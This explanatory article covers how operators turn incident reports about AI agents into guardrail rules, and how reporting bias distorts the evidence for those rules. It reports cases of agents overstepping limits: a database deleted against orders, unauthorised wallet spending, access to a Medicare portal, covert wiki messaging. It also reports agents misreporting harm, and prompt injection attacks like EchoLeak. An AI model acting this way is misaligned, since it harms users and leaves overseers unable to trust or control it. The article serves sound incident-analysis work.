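# Using incident reports to change the rules of a deployed AI system: reporting bias and lower-bound tests

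## Incident reports, rules and how one leads to the other

An incident report is a record that a person or a program makes when a deployed AI system has done harm, nearly done harm or made a wrong decision. Organisations that run AI systems collect these reports and often respond by changing a rule, meaning an instruction or check that alters what the system does without retraining its model. The practice matters most for AI agents, which use a large language model to read files, send messages and operate other software, and often take irreversible actions. Reports cover only the failures that someone noticed and chose to report, and some reports are wrong, yet the resulting rule applies to every case that fits its wording.

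### What counts as an incident

Different fields define "incident" differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes both definitions and analyses hazards with the same method as incidents. In aviation, "incident" means something milder. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns someone (McGregor, 2020, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*). People in medicine mostly use the term "adverse event".

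An operator who wants to repair rules needs a broader definition of an incident than the OECD's. If an agent refuses to send an invoice it should have sent, hardly anyone would call that a harm to rights or property, but it is a wrong decision and the operator wants to know about it.

Reports and events also need to be counted separately, because one event can produce many reports. McGregor's database files 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes under one incident number. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues public agent failures and demonstrated weaknesses. Its catalogue began with 602 candidates and had 487 records after 115 duplicates were merged.

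People were learning from incident records long before AI. McGregor credits air travel's safety record partly to the industry's shared archive of accidents and incidents. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for US aviation, and two US health agencies jointly collect reports of bad reactions after vaccination. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites both systems as precedents for AI. In 2020, McGregor presented the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press. Product managers and engineers were meant to search it to avoid repeating others' mistakes. The newest work uses reports to update a system's guardrail, the component that allows or refuses an action before it takes effect. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that stores policies drawn from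 the mistakes users report, and *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes one that turns feedback into formal rules. Both teams compare their work with AGrail, a 2025 guardrail that revises a written safety checklist as it gains experience. The evidence for LiSA and VEPA comes from benchmark cases in a simulated stream, not from live use.

### What counts as a rule

The most clearly defined kind of rule is a guardrail condition. Nguyen and colleagues describe each action of an agent as a record with fixed fields, including the data, recipient, purpose and authorisation. A rule pairs a condition on those fields with a decision. Their example refuses any action with confidential data and a recipient outside the organisation. Ordinary program code checks the condition in about a quarter of a millisecond and always returns the same answer for the same record. The weak point is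 the earlier step in which a small language model fills in some of the fields from free text, because it can get them wrong.

A line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, is also a rule. A small edit to these instructions can repair a failure or cause one. Ezell and colleagues give two cases. In September 2024 Anthropic added an instruction for its model Claude not to dismiss news from after its training cutoff as unverified or rumour, probably because Claude's earlier answers had confused users. In May 2025 someone modified the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok to dictate its response on a political topic, and Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

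Stored policies, the third form, are plain-language notes that the system looks up when a similar case arrives. Operators can also control an agent through its tool permissions, points where a person must approve an action, and hooks that roll an action back. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists these among the standard parts of an agent.

### Why operators change rules instead of retraining

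Retraining adjusts a model's internal parameters on new examples and needs many of them, but incident reports are few. Kim and colleagues point out that users rarely label cases systematically; they send an occasional correction, which is sometimes mistaken and sometimes a personal preference presented as a safety concern. Five such reports make a poor training set, but a person can read them and write a sensible one-sentence rule.

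Local norms are another reason, and perhaps the one that will last longest. An organisation may let colleagues share information for routine coordination but restrict a client's insurance details to people who clearly need them. Each organisation sets these boundaries itself, often without noticing until an agent crosses one, so no developer could have built them all into a general model beforehand.

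Rules have been faster to change than models are to retrain, but that advantage is shrinking. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guardrail at the security company Sangfor that is retrained to handle new threats. By hand, this took from a few days to a couple of weeks per threat, and the team managed three or four a month. An automated pipeline has cut the time to between 16 and 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, and it closed 14 of 15 new threats in two months. But the model has only 1.7 billion parameters, and each round starts from at least 30 examples, from which other models write about 4,000 training samples. An operator with six reports and a large model belonging to someone else lacks these conditions, but can put a rule into use as soon as a colleague has checked it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes this arrangement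 for a guardrail in large-scale production, where each new version is a peer-reviewed change to a configuration file, and calls it essential for making quick changes safely.

An attack in a new form may match none of the accumulated rules, which is why Ming and colleagues prefer retraining. A rule in a prompt or a memory helps only if the model applies it correctly, and it can become misleading after the system around it changes, as *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns. The risk that a rule will become misleading is one reason to keep monitoring it after its release.

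### From one failure to one rule

Suppose an office agent sends 1,000 files to outside contractors in a month. Forty of these shares are improper, meaning the file should not have gone to that contractor. People report 20 of the 40.

Suppose one of the forty is a client's price list that goes to a freelance designer. Nothing happens until somebody notices, which can take a long time even when the stakes are high. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two incidents with its own systems as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Whoever notices must then decide to write a report and know where to send it. A month before those disclosures, the company had published six other incidents and begun to introduce an internal process for reporting safety issues, as Fried and Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI discloses six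 new safety incidents*. A legal duty to report does not ensure that people do. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions.

Once the report about the price list arrives, a reviewer or a program groups it with others like it. A single leak is not enough to show which of its features mattered. The problem could be the client's file, the designer, or a missing confidentiality agreement. Comparing several similar reports helps narrow down the cause.

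Whoever reviews an incident must also ask whether the agent broke a rule or followed a bad one. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline whose policy offers $50 to customers who have a delayed flight and ask to change it. The airline meant to compensate everyone whose flight was delayed. An agent that follows the text will refuse a customer who complains about a delay but doesn't ask to change the flight. The policy text needs to be corrected, because making the agent more obedient would not help.

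The next step is a candidate rule, which someone has inferred from the reports but which does not yet affect any decision. The office example has two candidate rules. The broad one prohibits sharing any files with contractors, and the narrow one prohibits sharing client-marked files with contractors who have not signed an agreement.

Rules drafted from incidents tend to be too broad. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes an incident-response system and gives an example in which an agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. The agent deletes the copy, checks that no other sensitive file is exposed, and then writes a guardrail rule to prevent a repeat. The sample rule blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into user-level folders, whether or not the files are sensitive, so it would also stop a good deal of harmless copying. It takes effect immediately, based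 on one incident.

A gate is meant to catch this by testing each candidate rule before the rule can affect decisions. A reasonable gate uses the support and contradiction counts, which are the numbers of labelled cases that agree and disagree with what the rule recommends. A lower-bound gate computes from these counts a value that the rule's true accuracy very probably exceeds, and admits the rule only if that value is high enough. In VEPA, a rule that falls short stays on file while evidence about it accumulates.

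Admission of a new rule is provisional. The operator watches for regressions, which are cases that the system handled correctly before the change and wrongly after it, and VEPA suspends an active rule when later feedback contradicts it too often. Reports about the new rule's mistakes come in by the same route as the price list did, and the process repeats.

### Two kinds of wrong decision

A guardrail can make two kinds of error. A false allow leaks secrets by letting through an action that the guardrail should have stopped, such as the sharing of the price list. A false refusal stops an action that should have gone through. This holds up legitimate work, and if it happens often enough, people will look for a way around the guardrail. Almost any rule that reduces one kind of error increases the other, as a comparison of the two candidates over the whole month shows.

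| Over 1,000 shares | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that meet the condition | 1,000 | 50 |
| Improper shares refused | 40 | 38 |
| Proper shares refused (false refusals) | 960 | 12 |
| Improper shares still allowed (false allows) | 0 | 2 |
| Rule accuracy | 4% | 76% |

Rule accuracy is the proportion of cases meeting a rule's condition in which its recommendation is right. The broad rule catches every improper share but is wrong in 96% of the cases that meet its condition. The narrow rule misses two improper shares and is right about three-quarters of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on how harmful a leak is compared with a delayed file, which counting reports cannot determine.

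The operator cannot see this whole table. The agent's log shows the 1,000 shares and the inbox contains the 20 reports, but we know the figure of 40 only because we invented the example. Most of the work in using incident reports is reasoning about the missing numbers.

The operator also knows the exposure, an easily neglected number that counts the occasions on which the failure could have happened. Here it is 1,000 shares. Forty failures in 1,000 shares is a failure rate of 4%, while forty in 100,000 would be 0.04%, though the operator might receive the same reports in both cases. McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in aviation fatalities since 1970 after adjusting for passenger miles. A raw count of deaths would understate that improvement if people flew more. Public catalogues of AI failures usually lack an exposure figure. Kumar and colleagues have no figures for how many agents are running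 or how often they act, so they rule out estimating failure rates from their registry. NASA similarly warns that its aviation reports cannot show how often an event occurs in total or whether it is becoming more common.

### Too few cases, or the wrong ones

Evidence about a rule can mislead through chance error or bias, and the remedies differ. Suppose the operator draws 20 of the 1,000 shares at random and has a reviewer check them. Such draws will contain 0.8 improper shares on average, but about 44% will contain none, and an unlucky one might contain three. This variation is chance error, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

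The 20 reports in the inbox have a different defect, bias, which comes from having the wrong cases. People do not submit a report when a file reaches the right contractor, so the inbox contains only failures. Another year of reports would add more failures without removing the bias.

In Kumar and colleagues' registry, for example, 81 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted involved harm to a real party, rather than a demonstration that harm was possible. That is 24%, with a 95% interval (the usual allowance for chance error) of 20% to 29%. When the team left out the ten websites that had supplied the most records, the share rose to 40%, far outside the interval. The share depends heavily on who publishes the reports. Across the full catalogue, only 5 of the 285 records of disclosed vulnerabilities and research demonstrations involved real harm, compared with 179 of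 the 202 records of attacks in the field and failures without an attacker. So the percentage mostly measures how much security researchers reported relative to everyone else. Another thousand records from the same websites would narrow the interval without making it more informative about deployed agents.

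## Collecting reports that can be used

An operator can decide who can report failures, what information to request on the form and how long to keep the logs, but cannot make people notice failures. Those decisions largely determine whether anyone can derive a rule from a report months later.

### Who reports, and what they can see

| Channel | Who reports | What they can see | What they usually miss |
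|---|---|---|---|
| User feedback | People the agent works for | The result, and what they had wanted | Harm to other people |
| Staff reports | The operator's employees | Unwritten norms and business context | Failures outside their own work |
| Automated monitors | Programs, often another AI model | Every logged action | Effects outside the logged system |
| Researchers' disclosures | Academics and security researchers | Flaws they can trigger, traces on public sites | Everyday mistakes in private use |
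| Public databases | Editors and volunteers | Harm that reached the press | Logs, prompts, minor failures |
| Company disclosures | The developer | Logs and the model's written reasoning | Whatever the company has not found or prefers to withhold |
| Mandatory reports | The developer or provider | The same records | Anything below the legal threshold |

Users know better than anyone what they asked for. Many never report a failure, but their next message often reveals it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find failures from how users respond. People also catch problems that no automated check was looking for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. In February 2026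 OpenAI, which had no alert for a drop in logging, learned from a customer that it had stopped recording some of its audit logs.

Employees can recognise a failure that no rule covers. An employee who manages a client's account, for example, knows that the client's price list is confidential even if the file isn't marked. But that employee may also have given the agent access to the folder, and so may prefer not to report the failure.

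These worries don't apply to a monitor, but its output needs more work before it can be used. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for developers, describes a program that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The page warns that a flag only calls for review, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. Somebody therefore has to judge a flag before it becomes a usable report. A monitor can also miss the later effects of an agent's actions, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out can be invisible to the companies that host or deploy the agent. The office agent's monitor would record that the designer received the price list, but not that the designer passed it on.

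The flaws that researchers report differ from the failures that cause harm in actual use. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sorted 199 publicly reported agent incidents. Of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, 76 were prompt injections, in which text planted in a web page or email takes over the agent. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in actual use, only 2 were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker at all. The most common harm was lost data. An operator who relied on researchers' disclosures would therefore end up with many rules about prompt injection and few about data loss.

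Some researchers collect real events instead. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention, and scores each for overreach and deception. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) search open sources for cases of AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals, because behaviour seen in laboratory tests may not occur in real use.

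Public databases depend mostly on the press. One record, the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of news that several developers had lost files. It is enough to warn an operator about deletion, but not enough to base a rule on. News accounts also contain errors. Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed source they could find and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name. Two more records contradicted their sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster had investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

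### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

OpenAI began to publish incidents regularly only after outsiders had done so. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German software wiki, which OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known about the episode but not disclosed it. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI explained that it considered the episode similar to others it had already shared. Leaving out similar incidents makes the published list useless for estimating a failure rate, which requires counting repeats, though it may be a sensible way to choose what the public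 reads.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with its first six reports. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still withhold incidents, as Forlini (2026) notes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. A month later the list had grown to 19 incidents, most from May or June. According to Forlini, all four incidents added in October dated from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

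One of the four shows why company disclosures are worth having. During a test on 26 June, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI published parts of the model's written reasoning. The model had found the wallet's details in public, inferred from this that it could use them, and called the funds "effectively abandoned". This reasoning points to a rule about any credentials that an agent comes across, which is broader and more useful than the rule about cryptocurrency that a news story would have suggested.

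OpenAI was late in making the disclosure that mattered most to people outside the company. One of its agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The prime minister dated the access to 18 June, but OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September, 84 days later. Its review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Even so, Services Australia was best placed to fix the vulnerability, and it had no report from OpenAI to act on during that time.

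### What the law requires

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report any "serious incident", which means a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadline is 2 days for an infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report to the EU's AI Office.

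Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that an amending package has postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including the duty to keep logs, to December 2027 and, for some products, to August 2028. As a result, the duty to report has taken effect before the duty to keep the records that would explain a report.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. There are four triggers:

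- someone gains access to the model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last can apply before anyone is hurt. New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, adopts California's definition.

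Most of what OpenAI published falls outside these definitions. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki episode. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the episode does not clearly fit either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Legally required reports are therefore unlikely to supply much material for ordinary rules, since they will never include incidents such as a refused invoice.

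### Confidential or public, voluntary or mandatory

People write fuller reports when it is safe to do so. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compare 11 reporting systems in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. NASA's aviation system is voluntary, releases reports only in anonymised form, and protects reporters from civil liability and from losing their flying certificates, so pilots can safely describe their mistakes in full. The AI Incident Database is also voluntary, but it is public and gives reporters no formal protection, so an employee who misconfigured an agent would be unwise to report it there.

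Reports also lose detail when they are published. EchoLeak was a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let a malicious email extract confidential data. Ezell and colleagues found that the public advisories described what happened but left out the information needed to explain why the assistant complied. Pustozerova and colleagues raise the possibility that an attacker could cause an incident at a company that has to report it, just so that the report reveals the company's secrets. On the other hand, the wiki episode became known because its traces were public. If the recipient of a confidential report does nothing, nobody else can step in.

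Mandatory reporting brings in more of the serious events, but the reports are not necessarily good. Gailmard and colleagues note that voluntary systems suffer from missing and incomplete reports, while a very broad duty to report produces so many trivial reports that the important ones are hard to find. Tight deadlines can also make early reports less complete. The European Commission's template initially requires only a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause for a final report. A legal duty also has little effect on incidents that the company has not discovered, as with three of OpenAI's four incidents from June.

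Gailmard and colleagues recommend requiring reports of a short list of severe events and providing a voluntary channel for everything else. European aviation already combines the two, removes names from reports and does not punish reporters. A similar system would probably suit an operator's own inbox. Staff would have to report any leak of a client's file and could report anything else, and managers would not punish people for reporting their own mistakes. Nearly all reports of false refusals would come through the voluntary channel, so the operator has to keep it easy to use.

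### What a report must contain

A report's details should help distinguish causes that call for different rules. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are built into the agent, such as its training data, its system prompt or the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include the particular task, the tools available and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are failures to observe something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action. "Cognitive" here describes behaviour, without implying that the agent has a mind.

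The leaked price list could belong in any of the groups. Perhaps the system prompt never mentioned contractors, in which case a new line might be enough. Perhaps nobody had marked the file as confidential, and a rule that checks for the mark would have done nothing. Or the agent read the mark and sent the file anyway, which is a reason to put the check in a guardrail outside the model. To tell these apart, a reviewer needs at least the following:

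- the exact model and version, because a later version may no longer make the mistake;
- the system prompt and the other rules in force at the time, to show whether the agent broke a rule or followed a bad one;
- the conversation and the tool outputs that came before the failure, including what the agent read and which tools it could use;
- what the reporter thinks should have happened, since "it sent the file" could mean that the agent should have refused, asked first or sent a different version;
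- how and when someone found the failure, because a customer's complaint and a routine check pick up different kinds of failure.

For incidents that involve an attack, Pustozerova and colleagues would add what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, and on whose behalf it was acting. They also distinguish the tools an agent could have used from those it used.

Few reporters can supply all this, and they should not have to. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in reports while the developer keeps the complete ones for investigators. OpenAI lets users attach a conversation's identifier to a complaint so its staff can look up the logs. The reporter only has to add a sentence about what should have happened.

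This works only while the logs exist. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's default of keeping logs for 30 days, or up to two years for detected violations of its usage policies. An operator that kept logs for only 30 days would have deleted those of the 26 June wallet payment by September, when OpenAI discovered it. Even the EU AI Act's minimum of six months may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly.

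### Testing what a report claims

Most reports name a cause, but it is often a guess. Wang and colleagues built a system called ROGUE-AI to test such guesses experimentally. It reconstructs an incident offline with invented data, in two versions that differ only in the hazard the report blames. AI agents write the reconstruction, and a model from another company reviews it. After each run, ordinary code inspects the files, messages or accounts to determine whether harm occurred.

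One of the rebuilt incidents involved a coding agent from Replit, which deleted a customer's live database in July 2025 although the customer had forbidden any changes. According to the incident report, this happened because development work and the live site shared a database. In the rebuilt version, running the routine tests wipes 1,206 live records, while in the control version the same tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, which is good evidence that the report was right about the cause.

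The team verified 244 of its 253 incidents, judged 199 suitable and built 108 replications covering 96 of them. Five current models ran each version three times and caused harm in 18% to 33% of the sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of the control sessions.

No harm occurred in 51 of the 108 replications, and the reasons are useful for designing a report form. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 of the 51 with the same set-up, so those reports describe mistakes that current models seem to have stopped making. Another 11 replications lacked a product detail that the report had left out. In four attacks, for example, the product automatically displayed images in the agent's replies, and loading the image sent the data to the attacker. With the missing details restored, 8 of the 11 reproduced the harm. Twelve of the 51 never reproduced it, and for 7 of these the report gave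 the harmful command but little of the session that led up to it.

The study's headline figure, that 89% of the replications reproduced the harm, includes all the later successes. In the main runs, 57 of 108 (53%) did. A failure to reproduce the harm does not refute a report, because a model that causes no harm in 15 sessions could still have a true harm rate of up to about 20%. Rebuilding incidents is also somewhat unreliable. When another model rebuilt 11 of them without seeing the originals, the two versions agreed in only 6 cases on whether the incident recurred.

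Differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the models only 2%. This suggests that a report form should give most of its space to the files, permissions and tool outputs the agent was working with. The form should still record the model version, or the operator may write rules against mistakes that the current version no longer makes. The agent's own account deserves little weight, because Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

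### Merging duplicates

The designer, the account manager and the monitor may all report the same leaked price list, so one leak produces three reports. Suppose the labelled cases are 8 leaks that support a candidate rule and 2 proper shares that contradict it, so 80% agree with the rule. If each leak produces three reports and each proper share produces one, counting reports without merging duplicates gives 24 to 2, and agreement appears to be 92%.

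Duplicate reports cause problems even when they are spread evenly. If every case appears twice, a tally of 8 to 2 becomes 16 to 4 and agreement is still 80%. But the standard error, which measures the typical size of chance error, falls from 12.6 percentage points to 8.9. The evidence looks stronger without any new observations, so a lower-bound gate could admit the rule too early.

A program can safely merge reports that share a conversation identifier and concern the same action. For the rest, it can propose matches by system, time, action and affected party, and a person can decide the doubtful ones. People who compile public catalogues also have to merge duplicates. Kumar and colleagues did this for their registry, and Wang and colleagues did it for the results of six rounds of web searches.

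Repeated failures are harder to handle than repeated reports. The AI Incident Database calls them "variants". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) defines a variant as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known one. Grouping variants suits a catalogue, because its readers don't need the same lesson repeated. But anyone measuring a rule's accuracy has to count a second leak with the same cause as a second event. OpenAI's list mixes the two ways of counting. One of its 19 incident reports covers notes that a model left for itself on 27 occasions, and another covers something that happened "many" times, so the list covers more than 19 events.

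Sidhu and colleagues list how to count recurrences as an open problem. An operator repairing rules can settle it by counting each decision that the rule would have changed. If one mistaken instruction makes the agent send ten files in a batch, that counts as ten decisions, but the operator should record that they were a batch, because ten leaks with a shared cause offer much less evidence than ten unrelated ones. The operator should also keep the original reports after merging duplicates, because the overlap between independent reporters can help estimate how many events nobody reported.

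## Why reported failures are not a fair sample of failures

Merging duplicates shows how many separate events the inbox contains, but not how many are missing from it. In the office example, people reported 20 of the 40 improper shares and none of the 960 proper ones. For anyone writing a rule, the 960 unreported proper shares are a bigger problem than the 20 unreported improper ones.

### From an event to a record

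Several things have to happen before an event can influence a rule. First, the agent must face the situation, which is called exposure. If it never handles payroll files, the inbox will contain no reports of payroll leaks, but that is no evidence that the agent would handle payroll files well. Then the agent must fail, which excludes all 960 proper shares. After that, somebody has to notice the failure, decide to report it and find a channel that keeps a record.

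Suppose people notice 25 of 40 leaks and report 20 of those 25, and the operator records every report. The reporting rate is the product of the three shares, 25/40 × 20/25 × 20/20, or 50%. The operator sees only the 20 reports and cannot tell from them whether other leaks went unnoticed, unreported or unrecorded. A monitor would help if people aren't noticing leaks, and a shorter form would help if they notice but don't bother to report.

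Hospitals have measured unreported failures more carefully than AI companies have. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) took harm events that an earlier review had found among 770 hospital patients and asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured them (*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, 2025). The hospitals answered for 266 events. They had missed 49% of these, and the answer was unclear for another 16%, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025).

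Staff often knew about the event but did not count it as harm. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that staff explained 46% of the missed events as known complications or side effects. Roughly a sixth did not meet the hospital's criteria, which in several hospitals covered only serious injury or death. Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease, so staff had trouble noticing them. An earlier HHS OIG study, from 2012, found that 61% of harm events went unreported because staff did not see them as reportable, and 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but this time had not. An operator whose form asks about "security incidents" will probably miss refused invoices in the same way.

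People outside the organisation may also not know how to report a failure. A review of 21 studies found that many patients did not know they could report a drug reaction or were confused about how to do it, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*. A client whose price list has leaked is in a similar position, and may not even know that the office uses an agent.

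More reports are lost when one organisation has to report to another. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that, of the 94 harm events hospitals had definitely captured, federal or state requirements obliged them to report 15 to an outside body, and they reported 5. Public AI databases rely on even fewer channels. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, and that most of the leading sources were American or British news outlets. A failure that those outlets didn't cover, or that those four people didn't read about, was much less likely to enter the database.

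### How unequal reporting changes the odds

The damage to a rule's apparent accuracy depends on one ratio. Take all the cases that meet a rule's condition, and let *p* be the rule accuracy. People report a share *s* of the cases that support the rule and a share *c* of the cases that contradict it. Out of *N* cases, the operator can expect *N* × *p* × *s* supporting reports and *N* × (1 − *p*) × *c* contradicting ones. Dividing one by the other removes *N*:

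odds among reports = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *s*/*c*

Among the reports, the odds that the rule is right equal its true odds multiplied by the reporting rate when the rule is right, divided by the reporting rate when it is wrong. This assumes that each report is correct about what the agent should have done. Mistaken reports add a separate error that has to be handled separately.

If people report both kinds of case at the same rate, the ratio is 1 and the odds are unchanged, however low that rate is. If people reported 5% of improper shares and 5% of proper ones, the operator would receive about 2 reports of improper shares and 48 of proper ones. The operator would then correctly estimate that the broad rule, which prohibits all sharing with contractors, is 4% accurate. So under-reporting alone reduces the amount of evidence but doesn't bias it.

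In the example, the reporting rates are 50% and zero. The broad rule is right in only 40 of 1,000 cases, yet all 20 reports support it. Raising *c* slightly above zero hardly helps. Suppose one proper share in a thousand also draws a report, perhaps from a manager who suspected a leak, checked and found nothing wrong. The 960 proper shares then produce about one report that contradicts the rule. The true odds that the rule is right are 40 to 960, or 1 to 24. The ratio of reporting rates is 0.5/0.001 = 500, so the odds among the reports are 500/24, or about 21 to 1. About 95% of the reports therefore support a rule that is right 4% of the time.

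The reports are also a poor basis for choosing between rules. The narrow rule, which stops only client-marked files going to contractors without an agreement, has a true accuracy of 76%. With the same reporting rates, its accuracy estimated from reports would be above 99.9%, less than five percentage points from the broad rule's. The broad rule would have prevented all 20 reported leaks and the narrow one about 19, so an operator who wanted to prevent as many reported failures as possible would choose the broad rule and refuse 960 proper shares a month.

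An operator rarely knows the two reporting rates, but can use the formula to calculate how unequal they would have to be for the conclusion to fail. This ratio is the odds among the reports divided by the odds at the lowest acceptable accuracy. For example, if 19 labelled reports support a rule and 1 contradicts it, the odds are 19. If the lowest acceptable accuracy is 80%, the corresponding odds are 4. The rule's accuracy is therefore below 80% if people report supporting cases more than 19/4 = 4.75 times as readily as contradicting ones.

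| Agreement among reports | Ratio that brings true accuracy down to 80% | Ratio that brings it down to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.25 | 9 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 19 |
| 99% | 24.75 | 99 |

With 20 reports supporting the rule and none against it, the calculation gives no finite limit, which could be mistaken for proof that the rule is safe. A more cautious operator can repeat the calculation as if the next report contradicted the rule. With 20 reports for and 1 against, the rule's true accuracy would be 80% if supporting cases were 5 times as likely to be reported as contradicting ones.

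### How unequal reporting is in practice

Ratios of that size are common in drug safety. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. The variation between studies matters more than the median for judging a rule. In the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% of reactions went unreported, so the share reported varied ninefold, from 2% to 18%.

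Severity explains some of the variation in reporting, but not consistently. In five studies of general practice, a median of 95% of all reactions went unreported, compared with 80% of serious ones, so doctors reported serious reactions at about four times the overall rate. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. An operator therefore can't assume that the reports include the worst cases.

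Reporting rates vary widely even among life-threatening drug reactions. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe skin reaction. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. That is about 18 times the Canadian rate, though the comparison is rough because one figure comes from a national system and the other from a single hospital. If cases supporting a rule were 18 times as likely to be reported as cases contradicting it, 95% agreement among the reports would correspond to a true accuracy of 51%.

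All these studies compare one kind of harm with another. In most cases that contradict a restrictive rule, nothing went wrong, and people report those cases far less often than even the mildest side effect. For a rule such as "never share files with contractors", the ratio is therefore probably well above 18.

### Why more reports do not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error in self-selected data. It applies to any average, including the share of cases in which a rule is right:

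average in the data − average in the population = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of all cases that the data include, and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the cases vary. The important term is *ρ*, the correlation between a case's value and its presence in the data. Random sampling keeps *ρ* very close to zero, but it can be further from zero when people are more likely to report one kind of case than another.

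In the office example, each improper share has the value 1 and each proper share has the value 0. The true average is 0.04 and the average in the inbox is 1, so the error is 0.96. The inbox holds 20 of 1,000 shares, so *f* is 0.02 and the square root of (1 − *f*)/*f* is 7. The standard deviation is 0.196 and the correlation is 0.70. The product of these three numbers is 0.96, which matches the error.

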